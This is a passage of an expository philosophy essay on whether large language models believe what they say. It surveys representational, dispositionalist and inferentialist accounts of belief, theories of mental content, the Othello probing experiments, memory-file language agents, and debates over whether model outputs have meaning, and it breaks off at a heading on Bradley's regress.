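# Representational and non-representational accounts of belief in machines that make assertions

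## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine believes what it says?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. If you ask one of them for the capital of Australia, it will answer "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The sentence looks like a claim, it is true, and people act on sentences like it. Philosophers, and lately computer scientists and economists, disagree about whether the system that produces the sentence believes it, or believes anything at all. Some of the disagreement is about machines, but much of it is about belief, because philosophers have never settled what belief is, and accounts of belief that give the same answer for nearly every human being can differ on a chatbot.

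### How a language model produces a sentence

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage, the list contains no information about the surrounding words. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains that in each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a small network then transforms the result. After some layers, the list for "is" contains some information from "capital" and "Australia". The numbers the program computes along the way are its activations, and they are specific to that computation. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same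 from one conversation to the next.

The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give an example: after "The capital of Germany is", a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Because these probabilities are about which text comes next, a model might divide its probability after "The capital of Australia is" between "Canberra" and "the", since "the planned city of Canberra" is also a natural continuation. That split would not indicate doubt about geography.

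Researchers can partly read what happens between input and output. *MicroLens* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, with the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A tool that translates activations into words finds "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 7 onwards, and at the end of the prompt it finds "Texas" before "Austin". When the experimenters swapped "Texas" for "California" inside the network, the model answered "Sacramento". In most of its mistakes on such questions, the model named the state instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa. So the model reaches some answers through an intermediate result that never appears in its output. The rival accounts disagree about questions such as whether this result is a belief or part of one.

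The weights come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm works through a body of text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Engineers then adjust the weights further in posttraining, first using sample conversations and then human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

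In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system built to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so believes nothing. They argue that posttraining optimises a model for more than prediction, and that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. This reply is sound, but it only defeats one quick argument against machine belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea of machine minds, grant that training immediately pushes models towards plausible or pleasant text, and not directly towards truth.

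### Proposition, attitude, force and belief

The chatbot's sentence expresses the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the sharable objects of attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. They are sharable because a German speaker who says "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" expresses the same proposition, and one person can believe what another doubts. Content is a wider term that covers what a state or sentence is about and how it represents that thing. A map has content and can be wrong, though it is not a sentence.

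An attitude is the stance someone takes towards a content. One person may believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, another may wish that it were not, and a third may suppose that it is to see what follows. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the difference matters for machines because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that the earthquake has occurred or may have it as a goal. Belief also has a numerical counterpart, credence, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

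Force plays roughly the same role in speech that attitude plays in thought. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" have the same content but differ in force, because the speaker makes a claim with the first and asks a question with the second. The German logician Gottlob Frege saw that a declarative clause can lack the force of a claim. Someone who says "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, the embassies are there" has not claimed that Canberra is the capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case.

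Belief is the attitude we have when we regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). It need not involve certainty or reflection. Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given moment, and a sleeping geographer still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, and contrast it with an occurrent belief, a judgement that is active now. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where standing beliefs would be in the weights and active judgements in the activations. We could therefore look for a chatbot's belief about Canberra in either place, and what we find in the two may differ, for instance when a user has asked the chatbot to play a character who is bad at geography.

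### Saying without believing

A man who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and wants to send a rival to the wrong city, might tell him "Canberra is the capital of Australia". He has then asserted something true without believing it. Some early theorists held that nobody can assert what they do not believe. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think that insincere speech shows this to be too strong, but find it plausible that an asserter needs at least the capacity to believe or disbelieve what the sentence expresses. The liar has that capacity and could not lie without it, so accusing a chatbot of lying already assumes that it has beliefs.

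An actor who speaks a line about Australia on stage represents a character as asserting it. He does not assert it himself, whatever he thinks about Australia, and the audience has no reason to take it as his opinion. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed that conversation with chatbots is similar make-believe, in which users treat the program as a fictional character who makes claims. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop.

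Someone who reads out a script is at most relaying another person's assertion, and may not even understand the words. Several writers have likewise treated chatbots as proxies that speak for a person or a company. Williams and Bayne point out that it is hard to identify the person. Nobody at the company decided to tell this user about Canberra. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an experiment that offers a closer parallel to reading a script. The prompt gives a model a false capital, and the experiment records whether the model favours that capital or the one it memorised. A chatbot that answers "Sydney" because the prompt supplied "Sydney" is doing something like reading aloud. If it answers "Canberra" despite the prompt, it is drawing on something that training left in the weights.

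In *Articulating Reasons*, the philosopher Robert Brandom describes a parrot that says "That's red" but does not treat this as ruling out "That's green" or as entailing "That's colored". A parrot that said "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would likewise not take this to exclude Sydney or to imply that Australia has a capital. Unlike a liar, who understands his words but does not believe them, the parrot does not grasp any claim that it could believe or disbelieve. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" are raising a similar doubt, which is about meaning more than rote repetition. But Williams and Bayne note that chatbots, unlike the parrot, defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting them, and retract them when corrected. How far this behaviour is evidence of belief depends on what one takes belief to be.

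It is not obvious that the chatbot asserts anything when it produces the sentence. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine's "assertions" belong in scare quotes, because our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. Their model is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day, which has some features of assertion, several of them only in part. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a more deflationary option, in which an enthusiast might call the output "quasi-assertion" and say that it could still pass on knowledge as human testimony does, if all that matters is that an earlier information state reliably causes the sentence. A traveller could then learn from the chatbot where to find the Australian parliament, even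 if no one has settled whether the chatbot believes it. But if Bernard Williams is right about the concept of assertion, we have to settle whether the chatbot believes what it says before we can settle whether it asserts it.

### Representational and non-representational accounts

On the representational account, to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to have an inner state that carries this content and plays a belief's causal role. The role matters because a wish or a supposition could have the same content. To play it, the state must be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the account, took such states to be sentences in an inner language, and philosophers sometimes say, figuratively, that a believed sentence sits in the "belief box". Others prefer map-like structures, or states whose function is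 to track some feature of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this account. For the chatbot to have the belief, something in its weights or activations must carry the content about Canberra, and the system must draw on it both when a user asks for the capital and when a user asks which city to fly to for a meeting at an embassy. Representationalists disagree about what gives such a state its content.

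"Non-representational" is a messier label, because philosophers attach it to three separate claims.

One claim is that believing requires no content-carrying inner state. The encyclopedia's entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Dispositionalists conclude that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as a believer would. Interpretationists define belief by its role in explaining behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) adopts Goldstein and Lederman's formulation, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.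 Both kinds of philosopher can allow that Rudolfo, or the chatbot, has inner representations, but they deny that belief consists in having them.

Another claim about content is that relations between words and the world do not explain why a sentence means what it does. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom identifies the content of an expression with its inferential role, that is, its role in reasoning. On this view, called inferentialism, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has its content because it follows from some sentences, supports others and rules out "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Brandom can accept that "Canberra" refers to a city, but he denies that an explanation of meaning starts with reference.

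The remaining claim is that someone who judges does not stand in a relation to a proposition. Bertrand Russell defended this in 1912. He said that when Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, Othello is related to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio, but not to any further object composed of them. The judgement is true if there is a fact of Desdemona's loving Cassio, and false otherwise. Russell adopted this view to account for false judgements. If every judgement has a proposition as its object, then a person who judges that Sydney is the capital of Australia is related to something real, a false proposition, and Russell did not believe that the world contains such things.

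A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Russell is non-representational about judgement only. His Othello is related directly to people and relations in the world, so the theory keeps word-world relations, and it allows inner states that stand for Desdemona or Cassio. Robert Stalnaker is often cited for the opposite combination. He explains attitudes by dispositions to act but keeps propositions as their objects, modelling propositions as sets of possible worlds. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) counts Stalnaker's 1984 book as dispositionalist, while the encyclopedia's entry on belief lists it among works that seem to combine a causal-role view of belief with a representational one. Gilbert Harman is non-representational about content but insists on inner states. In his view, beliefs are inner representations that get their content from what tends to cause them and what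 they tend to cause. Some of those causes lie outside the head, so the clearest example is a stricter version of his view, which counts only the links between inner states.

These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a model's activations that separates true statements about capitals from false ones. The finding helps a representationalist who wants to credit the model with beliefs. It does not refute a dispositionalist, who can accept that such patterns exist, and it has no bearing on whether Russell was right about propositions. A long record of the chatbot's inferences from "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would interest both Brandom and the dispositionalist, but Brandom would use it to study what the sentence means, and the dispositionalist to study whether the system believes it.

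### Consciousness

Whether a chatbot is conscious, meaning that it has any experiences at all, is a different question, and most authors in this debate set it aside. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, and accepts that a thermostat can have some. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) ascribes beliefs to AI systems but declines to commit to their having a "mind" or "consciousness". Goldstein and Levinstein mention consciousness only as something a system might need, besides beliefs and desires, before it could be harmed. Millière and Buckner discuss it last, as a separate question, and report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious.

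Not every account of belief allows us to set consciousness aside. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes narrow dispositionalism, which counts only dispositions to behave and to pass from one mental state to another, from wide dispositionalism, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. If believing that Canberra is the capital partly consists in being disposed to feel surprise on hearing that the government has moved to Melbourne, then a system that feels nothing lacks part of the belief, however well it answers questions. Eric Schwitzgebel, a wide dispositionalist, has coined the term "belief*" for a similar state that can be attributed to a system without settling whether it has experiences.

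## Where would the content of a machine's states and sentences come from?

### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor worked out the best-known version of the representational account in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that thinking goes on in an inner language with its own words and grammar. In his view, believing that Canberra is the capital means standing in a particular relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Fodor called the relation computational because it consists in what the system's processes do with the sentence, and those processes react only to its form. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits react only to voltages, and its sums come out right because the voltage patterns correspond to numbers.

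Suppose a woman wants to visit the French embassy in Australia, and her mind contains the inner sentence CANBERRA IS THE CAPITAL OF AUSTRALIA. If the sentence has the role of a belief, she will combine it with what she knows about embassies, infer that this one is in Canberra, and book a flight there. If it has the role of a wish, she might sign a petition to move the parliament. If she only supposes it, she may draw the same conclusion about the embassy, but she won't book a flight.

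Fodor thought that the inner states had to be sentences because people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that Sydney is larger than Canberra can also think that Canberra is larger than Sydney, as one would expect if both thoughts use the same inner words. His 1987 test for whether a theory attributes beliefs and desires to a system is less demanding and doesn't mention sentences. As *AI Wellbeing* quotes it, the theory must posit states that can be evaluated semantically (as true or false, for instance), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. For example, people who want something and believe that an action will get it for them tend to perform the action.

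None of this explains why the woman's inner sentence is about Canberra. The English word "Canberra" names the city because English speakers use it that way, but nobody reads inner sentences and agrees on their meaning. Philosophers who hope to explain content by physical facts have proposed several conditions for having it, and Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against each. They apply the conditions to activations and don't address the meaning of the output text. They also set aside theories that treat content as basic or dependent on conscious experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could satisfy them.

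### Information, causes, structure and function

Smoke carries information about fire. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that something is so if, given certain background conditions, the state makes it certain. A looser and more common measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

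Here H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over its possible values, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. Suppose a question is equally likely to be about the capital of Australia or the capital of Canada, so the uncertainty is one bit. An activation that always takes one value for Australia and another for Canada carries the whole bit, while one that takes the same value for both carries no information about which country it is.

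A chatbot's activations plausibly carry information about capitals. In 1904 the Australian parliament chose a town called Dalgety as the seat of government, but it changed its mind four years later. If it had kept Dalgety, people would have written that Dalgety is the capital of Australia, and training on that text would have produced a different network.

Dretske's definition makes it unclear how anyone could falsely believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, because no state can carry information that is false. Dretske answered that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period, and can misrepresent it afterwards. Fodor objected that no principled line separates the learning period from the rest of life. A language model does have such a line, when engineers stop adjusting its weights. But its training text contains mistakes about capitals, so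 even then the state does not make anything certain. Looser measures of information allow for mistakes but are too permissive. Mutual information is symmetrical, so fire carries information about smoke as well as smoke about fire. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed. He therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour, and that the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions would exclude the ink when a traveller uses the map to find a street.

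According to causal theories, a state is about whatever causes it in the right way, just as a photograph of one identical twin shows that twin and not the other because that twin stood in front of the camera. "The right way" has to be defined so that mistakes are possible. A mule painted to look like a zebra can cause someone to think "zebra", so why does the thought mean *zebra* and not *zebra or painted mule*? Fodor answered that painted mules trigger the thought only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if nobody ever painted a mule.

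A text-only model has no direct causal contact with any city. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that an indirect connection is enough, since the city causes people to write about it and their writing shapes the network. They add that causal theorists must already be liberal about which causal connections count, because a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both. These replies show that a connection exists, but they leave open which link in the chain the state is about. Fodor's test seems to favour the word over the city. If the word "Canberra" stopped triggering the state, the city would stop triggering it too, but the word would still trigger it if the city vanished. Human vision raises the same puzzle, because we see cats only through patterns of light on the retina, yet nobody concludes that we think only about retinas.

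Two contributors to the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025) disagree on this question. Eliot Du Sordet distinguishes representing an input from representing its cause and argues that language models struggle to represent causes, though not as a matter of principle. Ayoob Shahmoradi holds that we can't take attributions of belief seriously in a system without senses. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the case against text-only systems in 2020 with a hyperintelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but when one of them invents a catapult, it has never encountered anything similar. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm judgement about what the octopus represents, but they think it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about particles they can't see.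 They cite experiments by Shai and colleagues in which networks that received only the outputs of a hidden process came to encode probabilities for its hidden states. Many current models also take images as input, so an objection from missing senses would not apply to them in the same form.

A map represents a country because the distances between points on the map mirror the distances between towns. According to structural theories, mental states represent things in the same way. Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar in Meta's Llama-2 model, where a simple linear readout of the activations for a place name could recover roughly where in the world the place is. Relations such as *capital of* also have a counterpart, since the step from the vector for "France" to the vector for "Paris" resembles the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo". If the vectors for "Australia" and "Canberra" fit the same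 pattern, the model contains a relation among vectors that mirrors a relation among places.

But many things can share one structure. A map of a country would work equally well for any other territory with the same layout. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick on the older model GPT-3 illustrates this. They gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples of only some directions, GPT-3 could name the others, so it had already learned how the directions relate to each other. It could also do this when the grids were rotated. The structure stayed the same, and the examples in the prompt determined which way was "left". Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may not be enough to give a state conditions under which it is true, and suggest combining it with other requirements.

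Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan pioneered, explain a state's content by what the state is for. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. On Karen Neander's view, the state represents small, dark, moving things because natural selection favoured it for responding to them. Such theories explain error easily, since a thing can fail to do what it is for. The standard difficulty is that selection doesn't distinguish between properties that occurred together in the past, such as being a fly and being small, dark and moving. A toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its state means *fly*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises another problem. If lightning assembled a perfect copy of a man from swamp matter, the copy would have no history of selection and so,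 on teleosemantic theories, no thoughts.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection. Weights that reduce prediction error persist, much as traits that aid survival do. Training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutation is random, but they see no reason why this difference should matter. Training might have selected the Canberra state for tracking which city is the capital, or for predicting the word that follows "The capital of Australia is". In accurate text, both lead to the same prediction, but a state that helps to predict "Sydney" in a confused schoolchild's essay also reduces prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text, as understanding physics would help in predicting a physics textbook. This is plausible for Canberra, since one state that tracks the capital could help with thousands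 of different passages, but whether training produced such a state or a patchwork of other solutions is still an empirical question.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, and their evidence makes it hard to maintain that models only shuffle words. But much of that evidence concerns conditions that theories of representation treat as necessary, and meeting several of them can still leave open whether a system's state is about a city or about a string of letters.

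### The Othello experiments

The most thorough test of these conditions uses a model trained on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Legality therefore depends on the current positions and colours of the discs, which a list of past moves doesn't directly show. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network has 25 million parameters and that over 99% of its moves are legal.

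Memorisation can't explain this, because there are far too many possible games. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made legal moves in those games. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model was not just relying on memorised sequences.

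To find out what the model does instead, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Their probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best ones were wrong only 1.7% of the time. So the activations carry information about the board. But a sceptic can explain this without assuming that the model represents the board. Perhaps the activations merely record the moves, and the probe has learned the rules of Othello and computes the position from them. This worry was serious at first, since linear probes did badly and only more powerful ones succeeded.

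To test whether the board existed only in the probe, the experimenters altered the model's activations until the probe read a different position, for example with one disc changed from black to white, and then let the model continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal in the game it had received. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. If the board existed only in the probe, editing it would not have changed the moves in this way.

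Nanda and colleagues then showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model represents the board linearly. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to label squares as black or white. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to whoever is about to move. Linear probes trained on those labels work, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to change the model's behaviour.

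Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn that if the outcome depends so much on the labels, researchers may easily read their own concepts into a network. That is a fair caution about probes in general, but in this case the better labels also gave the experimenters simpler control over the model, which is some reason to think those labels are closer to the model's own. Separately, Lin and colleagues found that the model uses something like thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to get from the board to its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that this may make the system less psychological.

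The board state carries information about a position in the game, mirrors the position's structure, and exists because it helped with the training task. The position itself is constructed from the moves and the rules. Much of the training data was synthetic, so no physical board was part of the causal history of those games. The gap between representing the text and representing the world, which was a problem in the Canberra example, therefore hardly arises. This makes Othello an excellent case for showing that a network can build and use an inner model, but a weaker guide to whether a chatbot's states represent real places such as Australia. Goldstein and Levinstein make the related point that the rules of Othello work like a grammar for moves.

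### From representation to belief

A state can clearly be a representation without being a belief. Yetman is confident that the Othello model processes representations but declines to say whether they are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) why it is harder to test whether a representation is a belief. If you change a disc in the model's representation of the board, you can work out from the rules of the game which moves should follow. But you can't predict much about what a person will do after you change her belief about which city is the capital unless you know what she wants.

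Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon challenge the step directly in a note, "Evaluating representationalist folk mentalism about LLMs". The view they evaluate combines the representational account with the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, or at least robust precursors of them. According to their abstract in the Conference on Philosophy of AI volume, neither probing nor intervention has uncovered representations of the relevant sort in state-of-the-art models. They conclude only that accepting the view "might be premature", and they offer their argument as a roadmap for further research.

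Friedman and Duede give one reason why the evidence might fall short. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act on it in court, without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, just as belief does. Philosophers tell them apart by varying the circumstances, since acceptance shifts with what is at stake and belief should follow the evidence. Using a probe to find that a model represents a sentence as true doesn't show whether the model believes the sentence or only accepts it. More recently, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Corona Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports internal states that track truth. Altering these states reliably changes what large models do, though the states cohere with one another only moderately well. These results count against the claim that nothing belief-like has been found, but they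 don't show whether the models believe or only accept.

Belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein don't decide whether chatbots have them. They reject the objection that chatbots can only produce text, because a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. Agents that write software strengthen the case for such dispositions, since they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones forms no lasting beliefs. They think the most serious threat is instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. If an inner state about Canberra guides the output under one phrasing and not under another, it doesn't play the role that Fodor assigned to beliefs. They suggest two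 replies but regard neither as established. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varying answers.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Language agents seem to fit Fodor's account almost exactly. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with other software so that it can observe, remember and plan. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with such agents. The program records what each agent observes, as ordinary English sentences, in a file called the memory stream. The language model scores the memories for importance, picks out those that matter to the current situation, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the file too, and the agent acts on it. One agent's initial description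 included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the town's residents and asked what they would like to do at the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* identifies an agent's beliefs with declarative sentences in its memory stream, and its desires with sentences that begin "You desire that". The sentences can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and we can predict the agent's behaviour from them much as we predict a person's. The paper concludes that the agents' language of thought is English. A memory file also partly answers the complaint about blank slates. If someone writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" into the file, the sentence is still there the next day and affects the agent's travel plans whenever the program retrieves it.

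Psychofunctionalists, who define belief by its role in a scientific theory of the human mind, may object that a text file plus a language model is too unlike human memory to count as having beliefs. Another objection concerns the source of the content. Fodor's inner sentences were supposed to have their content independently of anyone's reading them. The sentences in the memory stream are English, and English sentences ordinarily mean what they do because people use them. In Smallville, the language model does all the reading and writing. So whether the file contains beliefs about a party, or only marks that we can read as being about one, depends on whether the text a language model reads or writes can mean anything to the model or get meaning from it.

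### Can a model's sentences mean anything?

Someone who knows no French can read a French sentence aloud from phonetic spelling. He has plenty of beliefs, but we can still ask whether the sentence means anything when he says it. Goldstein and Levinstein use this case to distinguish whether a system has a psychology from whether its words have meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's words have no meaning, because words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models cannot plausibly have them.

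To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is, so her listeners will naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. They conclude that her own intention settled what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to follow one particular set of conventions. For example, "Canberra" can stand for a city, the Australian government or a British jet bomber, and a speaker who says "Canberra is old" has said nothing definite unless she has one of them in mind. She need not form this intention consciously,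 as long as her thought about the city explains why she produces the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying such intentions to a language model. The software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to units of meaning. The network then works on numbers, and the same kind of network could process proteins or brain scans, so nothing marks its numbers as standing for language. Training rewards only predicting tokens, and a partly random procedure picks the output. They also say a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to the animal or the sports equipment.

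That last claim holds only for the vector with which the computation starts. After attention is applied, the vector for "bat" in a passage about caves can differ from the one in a passage about cricket. Their claim that a model has no memories about places to draw on also fits poorly with the geographic information that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2. Their better argument is that any set of vectors can be interpreted in endless ways, so distinguishing two uses of "bat" is not enough to make either of them about animals. But the same argument could be made about neurons. The theories of content are meant to answer it, and anyone who thinks that one of them succeeds for activations has a reason to doubt the second premise.

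Other philosophers reject the first premise. Semantic externalists hold that facts outside a speaker's head determine what her words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's claim is false. Although she knows nothing else about Peano, her claim is about him because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. They argue that a language model also picks up its words from such a community. Its training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use, and that history connects "Canberra" with the city even if the model knows nothing about the place.

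Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalism but deny that it removes the need for intentions. They cite Saul Kripke, a founder of the view, who held that a person who takes over a name must intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They answered that the required intention would have to be very slight, no more than a general intention to take part in a language, and that they know of no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. But a general intention wouldn't determine which of the two kinds of bat is meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to be right on this point.

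Cappelen and Dever would drop intentions and let a name refer to the dominant source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, then when a model tells another Muhammad his credit score, the name in its output would refer to the boxer. The objection would be much weaker if a model kept separate information about different Muhammads. Researchers can investigate whether models do this.

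If chatbot output is meaningless, we need to explain why it seems to make sense and how people learn from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls over sand and happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. A passer-by can read the trail as if a person had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds there "ersatz meaning". People can learn from chatbot output by reading it the same way. For example, a user who asks about flying mammals and gets an answer about a "bat" will assume it means the animal, and will usually learn something true.

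### Photocopies and new names

Unlike an ant's trail, the output of a language model is plainly not an accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare the models with photocopiers. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him, although the photocopier intends nothing, because the copy derives in the right way from words that an author wrote. They call this derivative meaning. They argue that a language model's sentences can have it too, even though they are mostly new, because the individual words come from human text and the model arranges them in a way that depends on that text being intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

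Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model is sensitive only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and which produces exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would be the same model and give the same output. But a photocopier would also make the same copies in that community, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. So this test can't show that a language model's output has no meaning.

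Lederman and Mahowald find a different problem for the photocopier view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, where nobody calls him that. They also describe a sharper case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before the model drew them.

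Lederman and Mahowald consider whose intentions might still supply the content. The people who rate a model's answers during posttraining can't be the source, because models without that training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably manage the task. The model's makers might be like a thermometer's designer, who intends in advance that any reading stand for the temperature, even one that nobody has ever thought of. But then the same model would refer if its makers had built it as a chatbot, but not if they had built it to measure how probable sentences are. The user who writes the prompt may intend the new name to refer to whoever the story fits, but the answer would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the same prompt.

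The last possible source of content is the reader, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising. On Cappelen and Dever's version of this view, words mean whatever would give an interpreter the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before it rains. A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog has not used an English word.

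They suggest that the puzzle disappears if the model has beliefs and intentions, since it could then introduce a name as a novelist does. They think interpretationists already have grounds to say that it has them, because interpretationists attribute such states wherever they explain behaviour well. Much of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something other than the text may make it so. A representationalist could check whether the activations behind the name carry information about Robespierre, and whether replacing it with information about Saint-Just changes the rest of the story, as replacing Texas with California changed the answer about Dallas.

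## What joins the parts of a judgement into something true or false?

The propositional bond problem, which philosophers usually call the problem of the unity of the proposition, is the question of what joins the parts of a judgement into one thing that can be true or false. Explaining how each word in a sentence gets its meaning would not solve it. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona, Othello's wife, loves Cassio. "Desdemona" and "Cassio" stand for two people, and "loves" stands for a relation. Othello's judgement is false, but the list "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" is neither true nor false, though it mentions everything the judgement is about. The same list would serve equally well for the judgement that Cassio loves Desdemona.

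### Bradley's regress

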